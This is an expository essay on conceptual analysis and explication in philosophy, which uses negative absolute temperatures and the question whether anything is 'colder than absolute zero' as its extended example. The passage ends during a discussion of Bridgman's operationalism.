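# Conceptual analysis and the limits of intuitive concepts: from "colder than absolute zero" to "more general than human intelligence"

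## What is conceptual analysis?

Whether anything can be colder than absolute zero depends on what "colder" means. Absolute zero is 0 kelvin, about −273.15 degrees Celsius, and matter can approach it but never reach it. Physicists nevertheless assign temperatures below 0 kelvin to some systems whose energy has an upper limit. On the usual account, these systems are hotter than anything with a positive temperature, even though their temperatures are lower numbers. A good answer therefore has to consider whether the meaning "colder" has for soup and snow still holds for such systems.

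Conceptual analysis is the attempt to say what a concept requires, usually by testing proposed definitions against cases. Philosophers have mostly applied it to knowledge, freedom, justice and the mind. People may also need it whenever they use a familiar word for an unfamiliar case, as when they ask whether anything could be more general than human intelligence.

### Concepts and the method of cases

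Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". Philosophers dispute what kind of thing concepts are, but as a working definition, a concept is what people grasp when they understand a word, and what they use to sort the cases it applies to from those it does not. An English speaker who calls snow "white" and a German speaker who calls it "weiss" use different words for the same concept. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "star" is the set of all stars. Different concepts can share an extension. Every figure with three angles has three sides, and vice versa, but thinking of a figure as having three angles is not quite the same as thinking of it as having three sides.

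In conceptual analysis, an intuition is an unreasoned judgement about whether a concept applies to a described case. In *Experimental Philosophy, Conceptual Analysis, and Metasemantics*, Turner refers to the "snap judgments" people make in thought experiments.

A traditional definition lists conditions. A condition is necessary for being a square if nothing can be a square without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it must be a square. Having four sides is necessary but not sufficient. The analyst wants a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* shows two ways a definition can fail. "A four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad, because it includes trapezoids. "A red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow, because a square could be blue. The entry defines a square as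 "a four-sided regular plane figure" and notes that "regular" means having all sides the same length. This is also too broad, because a rhombus without right angles has four equal sides but is not a square, so "regular" has to require equal angles as well.

Philosophers want an analysis to hold for all possible squares. Even if every square in the world happened to be red, one possible blue square would refute the narrow definition. This is why philosophers spend so much time on imaginary situations.

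The procedure is called the method of cases. Someone proposes conditions for applying a concept, and others look for a case, real or invented, that meets the conditions but intuitively falls outside the concept, or the reverse. The proposer then revises the conditions or tries to explain the intuition away. Socrates already works like this in Plato's dialogues. In the *Euthyphro*, he asks for what all pious things share, not for a list of pious people or actions.

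### How an intuition overturned a definition

The best-known use of conceptual analysis concerns knowledge. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued against the definition on which a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, which can be true without being knowledge. Gettier argued that the same objection applies to close variants by Roderick Chisholm, who required "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer, who required "the right to be sure".

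The argument uses two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as when a normally reliable witness makes a mistake. The second is that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q because of that deduction, then S is justified in believing Q.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket.

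So the belief that Smith deduced is true, he holds it, and by the two assumptions he is justified in holding it. All three conditions are met, yet it seems plain that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true because of his own coins, which he has not counted, but he bases it on a count of someone else's.

Gettier relies on the reader to agree with this verdict, since he has no rival theory of knowledge from which it follows. Kriegel (2017), in *Metaphysics and Conceptual Analysis*, argues that the paper's real test was how its readers responded, and that they shared the intuition immediately. Experiments on whether people outside philosophy share it came later. If the intuition is right, the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge, though each could still be necessary. A defender of the definition could also reject one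 of the assumptions, but the result would be hard to accept. Someone who holds that a justified belief can never be false has to say that Smith's belief about Jones was unjustified, despite the president's word and a careful count.

Gettier's second case does not rely on the phrase "the man who will get the job", which might seem like a trick because Smith has Jones in mind when he uses it. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he has picked at random. Jones is in fact driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith again has a justified true belief that is hard to call knowledge.

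The obvious revision is to add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false step. Both of Smith's beliefs rest on one, so the revised definition correctly implies that he lacks knowledge. But suppose a driver looks at a real barn in a district where, unknown to her, nearly all the other barns are only painted fronts. She seems to rely on nothing false, yet many philosophers deny that she knows she is looking at a barn. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, describe the method's wider record as "counterexample after counterexample".

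### What analysis is supposed to deliver

On the ambitious view, a successful analysis of knowledge states what knowledge is. The analysis is a necessary truth that the analyst can reach *a priori*, that is, without observation or experiment. Repeated counterexamples are discouraging for anyone who expects such a truth to take the form of a short definition. They are less discouraging on Chalmers's account in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, which represents a concept by a function from scenarios to extensions. For each fully described situation, the function gives the things in it to which the concept applies. A person can have such a concept without being able to define it. Gettier's readers, for example, could tell that Smith lacked knowledge even though the proposed definition had failed and they had no other.

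The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argued in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* that any theory, not only a philosophical one, must first say what its subject is. People who ask whether there are Ks, or whether Ks are anything over and above Js, will not get far without "some conception of what counts as a K" (quoted by Laurence and Margolis). A Harvard seminar handout, *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), reproduces his comparison with bounty hunters, who are searching for a person but had better study the handbill describing them. According to Jackson, people find out what counts as a K by consulting their intuitions about possible cases, which is conceptual analysis.

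Kriegel illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that half of all thirty-year-old Spaniards in 1900 were male, and that a fifth of those men were unmarried. Then a tenth of thirty-year-old Spaniards were bachelors. The conclusion is correct, but it does not follow from the two figures alone. It also depends on the premise that unmarried men are bachelors, which comes from the concept of a bachelor. Similarly, a complete description of the world in the most basic terms would presumably not refer to policemen or ghosts. To work out from it that the world has policemen and no ghosts, one must know what it takes to be a policeman or a ghost.

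An inquirer almost certainly needs some idea of what she is looking for, but it is much less certain that intuitions about cases can supply it. Laurence and Margolis point out that people had the concept of bubonic plague for centuries without knowing that micro-organisms spread the disease. A person could have the concept while wrongly treating the symptoms as an infallible sign of plague. Her intuitions about who had plague would sometimes be mistaken, but her thoughts would still be about plague. Jackson replies to cases of this sort using the example of water. On his account, we learn by reflection that water is whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the rivers and falls as rain around here, and from chemistry that this liquid is H₂O, so we can conclude that water is H₂O. Laurence and Margolis deny that reflection can establish even the first of these claims without help from experience.

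Melnyk's *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis* explains why the armchair part of conceptual analysis is difficult. Many people who have the concept of a swan are disposed to infer that any swan is white. That inference is a mistake about swans and not part of the concept, so people who analyse the concept by examining their own inferences must already know which ones to disregard. Similarly, most people would automatically infer "colder" from "lower on the thermometer", and they cannot tell by introspection whether the inference is part of the concept of temperature or only a habit formed with ordinary thermometers.

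Chalmers, whom Laurence and Margolis count among the philosophers reviving conceptual analysis, expects much less from it than Jackson does. Chalmers holds that analyzing an expression can settle disputes about language, but that its power to settle anything else is "highly limited". Suppose a philosopher proves that "free will" refers to the ability to do what one wants. An opponent who thought that strict causal laws leave no room for free will can accept the proof but add that free will in this sense is not what makes people morally responsible. Their disagreement about responsibility remains. Chalmers would rather drop the question "What is X?" and ask which roles people want X to play, and what could play them. One could treat Gettier's result the same way, accepting that Smith's belief is not what people call knowledge, and then ask what is wrong with having a belief like his and whether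 knowledge in the ordinary sense is always worth the extra effort.

Chalmers does allow that some cases involve more than words. He thinks progress on the mathematical concept of a limit was substantive because the concept has so many uses, such as characterising derivatives and continuous functions. Jackson is right that a search needs a description of its object, and nothing in Chalmers's argument contradicts that, so their positions are closer than they look. They disagree about how far the ordinary concept should determine the description. When several descriptions fit the ordinary word about equally well, it seems better to follow Chalmers and say what each is useful for than to wait for an intuition that favours one.

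### The paradox of analysis

Even a correct analysis faces an old difficulty, which C. H. Langford named the paradox of analysis in a 1942 discussion of G. E. Moore's work. An analysis of the form "A is C" is trivial, like "a square is a square", if "A" and "C" have the same meaning, and wrong if they have different meanings. So no analysis can be both correct and informative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy* sets out a reply that draws on Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference, roughly what an expression stands for, and sense, how the expression presents it. An analysis is correct if both sides have the same reference, and informative if the right-hand side has a different or more detailed sense. A child who has sorted squares from other shapes for years can still learn something from hearing that equal sides are not enough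 to make a square. The reply explains how an analysis can teach people something about a concept they already have, but it does not by itself explain what makes one analysis better than another. "Three-angled figure" and "three-sided figure" stand for the same figures, yet neither looks like an analysis of the other. Moore said that the two sides express one concept in different words, and admitted that he had no clear solution.

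Beaney's *Sinn, Bedeutung and the Paradox of Analysis* drops an assumption behind the paradox, that an analysis must just capture what people already think. On his view, an analysis refines ordinary conceptions for particular purposes, within limits set by ordinary understanding. An analysis can therefore be informative, but an analyst may also be changing a concept while seeming only to describe it.

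### What a puzzling question may need

Conceptual analysis is only one way to resolve puzzlement, and often the wrong one. Sometimes we are puzzled because we lack a fact. Smith could have found out how many coins he was carrying by emptying his pocket, but not by reflecting on the concept of a coin.

Some disagreements are about what a term means. Two people may agree about what somebody wanted, what she could have done and whether to blame her, but still argue about whether she acted with free will. They only need to say which ability each of them means by "free will".

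In other cases, everybody uses the word in the same way, but the concept is still inadequate because it doesn't settle the case at hand or sorts things badly for the purpose. Someone then has to make a better one. Rudolf Carnap called replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one "explication", and Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, describes a recent movement, conceptual engineering, whose members design concepts partly for moral and political ends. Replacing a concept risks changing the subject. According to the handout on Jackson, a philosopher who replaces the ordinary notion of free action with a more convenient neighbour has only introduced a new notion with the same name, rather than correcting the old one.

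Other questions need no answer once it is clear why anyone asked them. Bertrand Russell wondered how "the present King of France is bald" could mean anything, given that there is no such person. The puzzle arose from treating "the present King of France" as a name, which has to stand for someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell's 1905 solution was to rewrite the sentence as a claim that exactly one thing is a King of France and that anything which is a King of France is bald. No phrase in the new version has to stand for a particular king, so the sentence can be meaningful even though there is no king.

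To answer the question about absolute zero, we need physicists to find out whether a system can have a temperature below 0 kelvin. We may also need to decide what "colder" means. In everyday life, the object with the lower temperature is always the one that takes in heat, so nobody has had to say which of these properties makes it colder.

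## Can anything be colder than absolute zero?

Nothing can be colder than absolute zero if the colder of two objects is the one that takes in heat when they touch, but something can be if "colder" only means having a lower temperature in kelvin. The word has both meanings because scientists have changed the test for temperature several times. Each new test roughly agreed with the old one about familiar objects but implied something different about whether there is a lowest temperature.

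### From touch to the thermometer

John Locke pointed out in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. In the usual demonstration, someone holds one hand in a basin of hot water and the other in a basin of cold water for a minute, then puts both in a basin of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cold to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the hand that was in cold water. It has only one temperature, so the two feelings cannot both be reliable guides to it.

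Touch also misleads us about objects at the same temperature. On a freezing morning, a steel railing feels colder than the wooden bench next to it, although both have been outside all night. How cold something feels depends on how fast our skin loses heat, and steel carries heat away faster than wood. In a sauna, by contrast, a steel nail feels hotter than the wooden bench around it. Touch gives us no evidence about whether there is a coldest thing, and our hands go numb long before we could compare two very cold objects.

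A thermometer replaces the skin with a substance that expands when heated. It works because objects left in contact eventually stop exchanging heat, after which the thermometer gives the same reading for each. It gives one reading for the lukewarm basin and shows that the railing and the bench are equally cold. But each kind of thermometer has a limited range. Mercury freezes at about −39 degrees Celsius, and the potter Josiah Wedgwood's kilns were too hot for a mercury thermometer, so in the 1780s he measured their heat by the shrinkage of clay.

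Zero on the Celsius scale marks only the freezing point of water, so the numbers on a thermometer do not imply a lowest temperature. The first evidence of a limit came from gases. For each degree of cooling at constant pressure, a gas shrinks by about 1/273 of the volume it has at 0 °C. If this continued, its volume would reach zero at about −273 °C. *Does classical thermodynamics need a third law?* (2026) describes this extrapolation as the historical origin of absolute zero. Since volume cannot be negative, the extrapolation suggested that nothing could be colder, but the argument was weak because real gases turn to liquid before they get that cold. At most, it showed that an ideal-gas thermometer would stop working at −273 °C.

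### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on how mercury, air or any other substance behaves. He based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work, and passes the rest to a cold body. Carnot had argued that all reversible engines running between the same two bodies are equally efficient, whatever they are made of. Their efficiency therefore depends only on the two temperatures, so Thomson could use it to define temperature.

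On the scale that Thomson settled on in the 1850s, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat rejected to the heat taken in:

T_cold / T_hot = Q_cold / Q_hot

If a reversible engine takes 100 joules from a boiler and rejects 50 joules to a pond, the pond's absolute temperature is half the boiler's. The engine turns the other 50 joules into work, so its efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, or one half.

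Zero now has a physical meaning. A reversible engine would reject no heat to a body at absolute zero, because it would turn all the heat it takes from the boiler into work. A body with a lower temperature would apparently let the engine produce more work than the heat it took from the boiler, which seems to violate the conservation of energy. This is a much better reason to believe in a lowest temperature than the argument from the volume of an imaginary gas.

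However, this limit has the number zero partly by convention. Thomson had proposed a different absolute scale in 1848, on which every degree corresponds to the same amount of work from a given quantity of heat. On that scale, the coldest possible state would be infinitely many degrees down. Both scales put objects in the same order from cold to hot, so the choice between them makes no physical difference. But someone who had learned only the 1848 scale would probably never have asked what lies below the coldest state.

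### Why nothing can reach absolute zero

According to the third law of thermodynamics, as *An Extended Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) states it, no system can reach absolute zero. Magnetic cooling shows why. Physicists put a magnetic salt in contact with something already cold and switch on a strong magnetic field. The field lines up the salt's atomic magnets, and the salt gives off heat. They then isolate the salt and slowly remove the field. The atomic magnets become disordered again, which takes energy from the vibrations of the atoms, so the salt gets colder.

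The amount of cooling depends on how much the field changes the salt's entropy, a measure of its disorder. Near absolute zero the salt has almost no disorder with or without the field, so the field changes its entropy less and less as the salt gets colder. Each round therefore cools the salt less than the one before, and no finite number of rounds reaches absolute zero. Cooling a substance by squeezing and expanding it has the same limit.

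Removing a joule of heat takes more work as a sample gets colder, but this does not by itself rule out reaching absolute zero with a finite amount of work, because a colder sample also contains less heat to remove. An ideal refrigerator needs 299 joules of work to pump one joule of heat out of a sample at 1 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin. If the sample is at a thousandth of a kelvin, it needs about 300,000. Physicists have cooled gases to less than a billionth of a kelvin.

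A system at absolute zero is in its lowest energy state and has no energy left to give up. Its particles would still move, because according to quantum mechanics even this state involves some motion.

### Temperature as a slope

Many textbooks describe temperature as proportional to the average kinetic energy (energy of motion) of a body's particles. If this were the definition, a temperature below absolute zero would be impossible, since kinetic energy cannot be negative. In *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021) accept the textbook statement for most physical systems but deny that it defines temperature in general. The general definition uses entropy.

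Physicists usually define the entropy S of a system as k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, ln is the natural logarithm, and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that are compatible with the system's energy E. Temperature T is then given by

1/T = dS/dE

1/T is the entropy a system gains per unit of added energy, so a joule of heat adds more entropy to a cold body than to a hot one. Suppose one joule passes from a large body at 400 kelvin to a large body at 200 kelvin. The hot body loses 1/400, or 0.0025, joules per kelvin of entropy, and the cold body gains 1/200, or 0.005. Total entropy rises, so the transfer can happen spontaneously. The reverse transfer would lower total entropy, which is why we never see it. Heat stops flowing when both bodies have the same dS/dE, which is why dS/dE is a good measure of temperature.

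The definition does not require the slope to be positive. If adding energy reduces the number of possible arrangements, then entropy falls as energy rises, and T is negative. (Most physicists accept this, although *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013) defends a different entropy, on which temperature is never negative.)

Ordinary matter never behaves like this. Its particles can always move faster, so adding energy increases the number of ways to distribute it among them. Baldovin and colleagues prove that entropy always rises with energy in systems where the particles have ordinary kinetic energy, the potential energy depends only on their positions, and energy is the only conserved quantity. A negative temperature normally requires a system whose energy has an upper limit.

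The probability that a particle occupies a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so higher-energy states are less likely when T is positive and more likely when T is negative. If T were negative and there were no highest energy, the probabilities would keep growing with energy and could not add up to one.

### A system with two energy levels

The simplest system with an upper limit consists of N particles that can each have energy 0 or e. With four particles, there is one way for none to be excited, four ways for one, six for two, four for three, and one for all four. Adding energy increases the number of arrangements until half the particles are excited, and reduces it after that.

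For a large number of particles, let x be the fraction that are excited. The energy per particle is xe, and counting the arrangements gives an entropy per particle of

S/N = −k [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

The slope of entropy against energy is then (k/e) ln((1 − x)/x), so that

kT/e = 1 / ln((1 − x)/x)

The quantity kT/e is the temperature measured in units of e/k. Its reciprocal, e/kT, is the inverse temperature in corresponding units.

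| Fraction excited (x) | Entropy per particle | Temperature (kT/e) | Inverse temperature (e/kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.056k | 0.22 | 4.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.562k | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 0.49 | 0.693k | 25 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.693k | infinite | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.693k | −25 | −0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.562k | −0.91 | −1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.056k | −0.22 | −4.60 |

Two samples of equal size, one with x = 0.25 and the other with x = 0.75, have temperatures of 0.91 and −0.91. They are then placed in contact so that they can exchange energy only with each other. Someone who assumed that heat always flows towards the lower number would expect the negative sample to take in heat, while someone who averaged the temperatures would expect both samples to end up at zero.

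The combined system has the most possible arrangements when the energy is spread evenly, with x = 0.5 in both samples. To reach that state, 0.25e of heat per particle must flow from the sample with the negative temperature to the other. The entropy per particle rises from about 0.562k to 0.693k. Both samples gain entropy because both move towards x = 0.5, one from above and the other from below. Their final temperature is infinite, which means only that equal numbers of particles are in the two levels.

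The same thing happens if the positive sample is much hotter. Suppose x is 0.49 in one sample, which gives a temperature of 25, and 0.75 in the other, which gives −0.91. Both end up at x = 0.62, so the sample at −0.91 has again given up heat. Fewer than half of the particles are excited in any sample with a positive temperature, and more than half are excited in any sample with a negative one, so heat always flows from negative to positive in samples of this kind. It also flows from −0.22 to −0.91, because a negative temperature nearer to zero is hotter than one further away.

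A body at a positive temperature gains entropy when it absorbs energy, while any system at a negative temperature gains entropy when it loses energy. Total entropy therefore rises when energy passes from the negative-temperature system to the positive-temperature body, whatever they are made of.

### The apparent jump at infinity

As x increases through 0.5, the temperature goes up to infinity, switches to minus infinity, and then rises towards zero from below. The particles change only gradually during this switch. A few more of them become excited, and the entropy curve goes smoothly over its maximum.

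The jump comes from dividing by a number that passes through zero. Suppose a driver slows down, stops and then reverses, so her velocity goes from 10 to 0 to −10 kilometres per hour. If she recorded hours per kilometre instead, the figure would rise from 0.1 to infinity, jump to minus infinity, and then rise to −0.1, even though the car's velocity changed smoothly throughout.

Physicists can avoid the jump by using inverse temperature, 1/kT, usually written β. As a system gains energy, β falls steadily from plus infinity at absolute zero, through zero at infinite temperature, to minus infinity when the system has as much energy as possible. Heat always flows from the system with the smaller β to the one with the larger β, even when β is negative. In the first example above, the inverse temperatures are 1.10 and −1.10, and the samples end up between them, at 0. Baldovin and colleagues see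 no fundamental reason to use T instead of β, and regard the practice as inherited from the early study of heat.

On this scale, negative temperatures are far from absolute zero. Temperatures slightly above and slightly below 0 kelvin are at opposite ends of the range from cold to hot, because β is a huge positive number for the first and a huge negative number for the second. To get from the first to the second, a system has to gain energy and pass through infinite temperature, without crossing absolute zero. The third law, which forbids reaching absolute zero, therefore does not rule out producing a negative temperature.

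### Negative temperatures in the laboratory

The physicist Norman Ramsey set out three requirements for a negative temperature in 1956. The system must be in thermal equilibrium, so that it has a temperature. Its possible energies must have an upper limit. It must also be thermally isolated from everything that does not meet these two conditions, including all ordinary matter. Ordinary matter can only have a positive temperature, so if it exchanges heat with a negative-temperature system for long enough, both end up at a positive temperature.

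Purcell and Pound (1951) had already met these requirements with the nuclei in a crystal of lithium fluoride. The nuclei act as tiny magnets, and their energy is lowest when they point along a magnetic field. Baldovin and colleagues report that nuclear magnets in such a crystal interact with each other in about a hundred-thousandth of a second, but take minutes to exchange energy with the rest of the crystal. *The Grüneisen parameter applied to critical phenomena* (2024) puts this second time at about five minutes for the lithium nuclei in a field of 0.64 tesla. During those minutes, the nuclei can have their own temperature.

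Purcell and Pound let the nuclei settle in a strong field and then reversed the field too quickly for the nuclei to follow. Most of the nuclei that had pointed along the field now pointed against it, so high-energy states became more common than low-energy ones. In a simple model of the nuclei, this changes a temperature T into −T. Over the next few minutes, the nuclei gave up energy to the crystal and returned to its positive temperature. Abraham and Penrose (2017), in *Physics of negative absolute temperatures*, reanalysed the thermodynamics of the experiment and confirmed that the temperature was negative. Only the nuclear magnets had this negative temperature. The atoms of the crystal kept vibrating as usual, and the crystal would have felt normal to the touch.

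Negative temperatures are also possible for the motion of particles, not just for nuclear magnets, which stay in place. Braun, Ronzheimer and colleagues showed this with about 110,000 potassium atoms in *Negative Absolute Temperature for Motional Degrees of Freedom* (2012; published in *Science* in 2013). They held the atoms in an optical lattice, a regular pattern of laser light in which atoms sit in wells.

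The group had to put an upper limit on every form of energy the atoms could have. In a lattice, quantum mechanics confines kinetic energy to separate bands, so atoms that stay in the lowest band cannot exceed its upper edge. The group also had to make the atoms attract each other, which limited their interaction energy, and replace the usual bowl-shaped trap with a hill, from which atoms would normally roll away, to limit their potential energy.

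The group began with an ordinary gas of repelling atoms at a very low positive temperature and made the lattice so deep that the atoms could hardly move between wells. This locked most of the atoms in place, one to a well. The group then used a magnetic field to switch the interaction from repulsion to attraction, and turned the bowl into a hill. The locked state is compatible with both settings, so the switch ideally creates no entropy. Finally, the group made the lattice shallower so that the atoms could move again.

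A photograph of the released gas showed sharp peaks at the momenta that correspond to the highest kinetic energy in the band. The distribution of energies fitted a temperature of −2.2 J/k, where J is an energy that measures how readily atoms hop between wells. A comparison gas that kept its repulsion and its bowl had a fitted temperature of 2.7 J/k. The fits ignore the uneven filling of the lattice, so these values are upper limits on how far each temperature is from zero. With the best choice of hill, the orderly pattern in the negative-temperature gas lasted for more than 600 milliseconds. It decayed about as fast as the pattern in the comparison gas, which suggests that the decay did not depend on the sign of the temperature.

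The result is striking because a gas of atoms that attract each other would normally collapse. The phrase "colder than absolute zero" also seems particularly unsuitable here, because particles at absolute zero move as little as possible, while these atoms had gathered at the highest kinetic energy the band allowed.

Physicists now use such gases to study other effects. Hasan, Donini and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluid-Mott transition in a frustrated triangular optical lattice*, put potassium atoms in a triangular lattice to study geometric frustration, which arises when interactions push neighbours towards opposite states but three in a triangle cannot all be opposite to one another. The atoms show this behaviour at the top of the energy band, and a negative temperature keeps them there without the heating that other methods cause. Frustration made the superfluid state much more fragile,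 and it broke down when the interaction between atoms was about 8.2 times the hopping energy, compared with 21.9 times for a gas at a positive temperature in the same lattice.

Lars Onsager made the oldest prediction of negative temperatures in 1949, for vortices (whirlpools) in a flat fluid with a boundary. A vortex is fully described by its position, and the boundary limits the possible positions, so the number of arrangements eventually falls as the energy rises. At high energies, vortices that rotate in the same direction should gather into large clusters. Gauthier, Reeves and colleagues tested this in *Giant Vortex Clusters in a Two-Dimensional Quantum Fluid* (2018) by sweeping two "paddles" of laser light along the edges of an oval trap holding ultracold rubidium gas.

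The vortices, nine on average, formed two clusters and stayed at a negative temperature throughout the ten seconds of observation, about fifty times as long as a cluster took to turn over. When the group stirred the gas with a grid of small barriers instead, the vortices scattered and 60 per cent of them disappeared. The group could not see which way each vortex was rotating, so it inferred the directions from the vortices' positions, with support from simulations. Another team, led by Kristian Helmerson, independently found negative-temperature vortices in a similar gas. As with the lithium nuclei, only one part of the system had a negative temperature. The gas as a whole was at a positive temperature, just above absolute zero.

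Several groups have since studied negative temperatures using light. An optical fibre can carry light in a limited number of patterns, or modes, and each mode acts as an energy level. In *Observation of light thermalization to negative temperature Rayleigh-Jeans equilibrium states*, Baudin, Garnier and colleagues (2023) sent laser pulses through 12 metres of fibre with 45 modes. They scrambled the beam beforehand to vary its energy while keeping its power the same. By the end of the fibre, the light had redistributed itself among the modes, and at high energies the higher modes carried more power than the lower ones. The theory of thermal equilibrium matched these results without any adjustable parameters. *A comprehensive review on developments of synthetic dimensions* (2025) describes an experiment with pulses circulating in two loops of fibre, in which light at a negative temperature became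 hotter after a sudden expansion.

Ferraro, Mangini and colleagues (2025), in *Negative absolute temperature attractor in a dense photon gas*, found that raising the power alone can turn the temperature of light from positive to negative. In their 15-metre fibre with five modes, most of the light was in the lowest mode at low power. As they raised the power, the light first spread evenly over the modes and then moved to the two highest, which came to carry about 90 per cent of it. The calculated temperature rose to infinity, switched to minus infinity and rose from there. The measured distributions agree well with the group's model, but it relies on an equation that they assumed rather than derived, so the change in the light is better established than the exact temperatures.

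The word "temperature" also means less in these fibres. Baudin and colleagues express it in watts per metre, not in kelvin, and calculate it from the power and energy of the beam. Ferraro and colleagues say that nobody can measure such a temperature directly. It does predict how light spreads over the modes, and Baudin and colleagues suggest letting two beams exchange energy in one fibre to see how one cools the other. Until someone tries this experiment, the nuclei and atoms are better evidence about which systems are hotter than others. The concept of negative temperature itself is "now broadly accepted", according to *Spatio-temporal equilibrium thermodynamics of guided optical waves at positive and negative temperatures* (2025).

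### Lower numbers and colder things

Temperatures on the kelvin scale can be below zero. If "colder" means "having a lower temperature in kelvin", then the potassium gas was colder than absolute zero. But this depends on the choice of scale. If physicists reported −β instead, which rises steadily from the coldest states to the hottest, the same gas would have had a higher number than anything at a positive temperature, and nobody would have called it cold.

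If "colder" refers to the direction of heat flow, nothing can be colder than absolute zero, whatever scale is used. A colder object would have to take heat from a body at absolute zero, but that body would be in its lowest energy state and could not lose any. The definition of temperature also rules it out, because a colder body gains more entropy per joule, and this gain already grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. *Collective thermalization, work reliability, and resource bounds* (2026), a theoretical paper on quantum engines, accordingly describes negative-temperature states as hotter than every positive-temperature state "rather than colder than absolute zero".

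An engine whose hot body has a negative kelvin temperature can have an efficiency above 100 per cent and still conserve energy, because it takes heat from both bodies. Kelvin's engines seemed to exclude temperatures below zero because they would allow such efficiencies. If the hot body is at −300 kelvin and the cold body at 300 kelvin, the efficiency is 1 − (300/−300), which is 2. When the engine removes a joule from the negative-temperature body, that body's entropy rises by 1/300 joules per kelvin. The engine can then remove a joule from the other body, which lowers that body's entropy by the same amount, and turn both joules into work. The efficiency exceeds 1 only because the formula divides the work by the heat from the hot body alone.

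An engine can run on a negative-temperature body alone and turn all the heat it takes into work, which the usual version of the second law forbids. Ramsey therefore amended the law so that, for a negative-temperature body, it forbids turning work entirely into heat in that body instead. Bauer (2026), in *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath*, argues that heat still flows from hot to cool in such an engine. He assigns a temperature to a collection of working machines, based on how uncertain their states are, and finds in his examples that they are cooler than the negative-temperature body that drives them. The engine is not a net source of energy, since someone has to do work to put the body into its negative-temperature state.

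## How should a concept be extended when intuition gives no verdict?

At negative absolute temperatures, heat can flow from a system with a lower temperature to one with a higher temperature. Ordinary use does not settle whether "colder" then refers to the lower temperature or to the direction of heat flow, so anyone who uses the word there has to extend the concept, and some extensions work better than others.

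### Carnap's method

The best-known way to do this is explication, which Rudolf Carnap described in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) as replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The new concept has to serve a stated purpose. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides explication into two steps. First, the theorist makes clear which concept she wants to replace. If the word has several senses, she picks one. Somebody explicating "true", for example, might explain that she means true sentences and not true friends. She also describes cases where the concept plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not. Second, she states rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory that will use it.

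Carnap gives the example of fish. The everyday concept suits fishmongers, but biologists needed a different one, which Carnap called *piscis* and defined, with some simplification, as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Whales, which people used to count as fish, are not *piscis*. On Carnap's account, biologists adopted the new concept because more generalizations are true of the animals it groups together, not because they discovered that everyone had been misapplying the everyday one.

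Carnap set four requirements for the new concept, all of them matters of degree. It must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of the relevant uses, although it may reclassify even clear cases, as when whales stopped counting as fish. It must be more exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant appearing in many general statements, such as scientific laws or mathematical theorems. If two candidates do about equally well on these three requirements, the simpler one is better.

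Temperature meets all four. "Warm" only sorts things into warm and not warm, "warmer" puts them in order, and temperature gives each a number. The order of the numbers mostly agrees with how things feel. The numbers also distinguish two rooms that differ by 0.04 degrees Fahrenheit, which nobody could do by touch, and they appear in simple laws, such as the one relating the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume.

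Because the old concept is inexact, no replacement can be uniquely correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, a concept can have several replacements at once, each for its own purpose. In 2006, after astronomers had found several bodies similar to Pluto, the International Astronomical Union adopted a new definition of "planet". Under this definition, a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine accepted planets met these conditions, but Pluto did not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats this as a largely unproblematic case, although Pluto had been as clear an example of a planet as whales had been of fish.

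The requirement of similarity is the hardest to apply, since Carnap did not specify in what respects the two concepts must be alike. W. V. O. Quine suggested listing the jobs that the old concept does and checking whether the new one does them. Mathematicians use ordered pairs, such as the two coordinates of a point on a map, and need only that (x, y) and (z, w) be the same pair exactly when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which meets this condition. Other definitions meet it too, so mathematicians can use whichever they like. Temperature is harder because it has several jobs, and for some systems no definition does them all.

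### Measuring beyond the range of the instruments

Physicists usually need new instruments to extend a measurable concept, which raises the question of whether they are still measuring the same thing. Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". We measure a football pitch with a tape and the distance to a star with light, so according to Bridgman these are two concepts of length and, strictly speaking, should have two names. By the same reasoning, temperature measured with mercury and temperature measured with an electric current are different concepts, even when the numbers agree.

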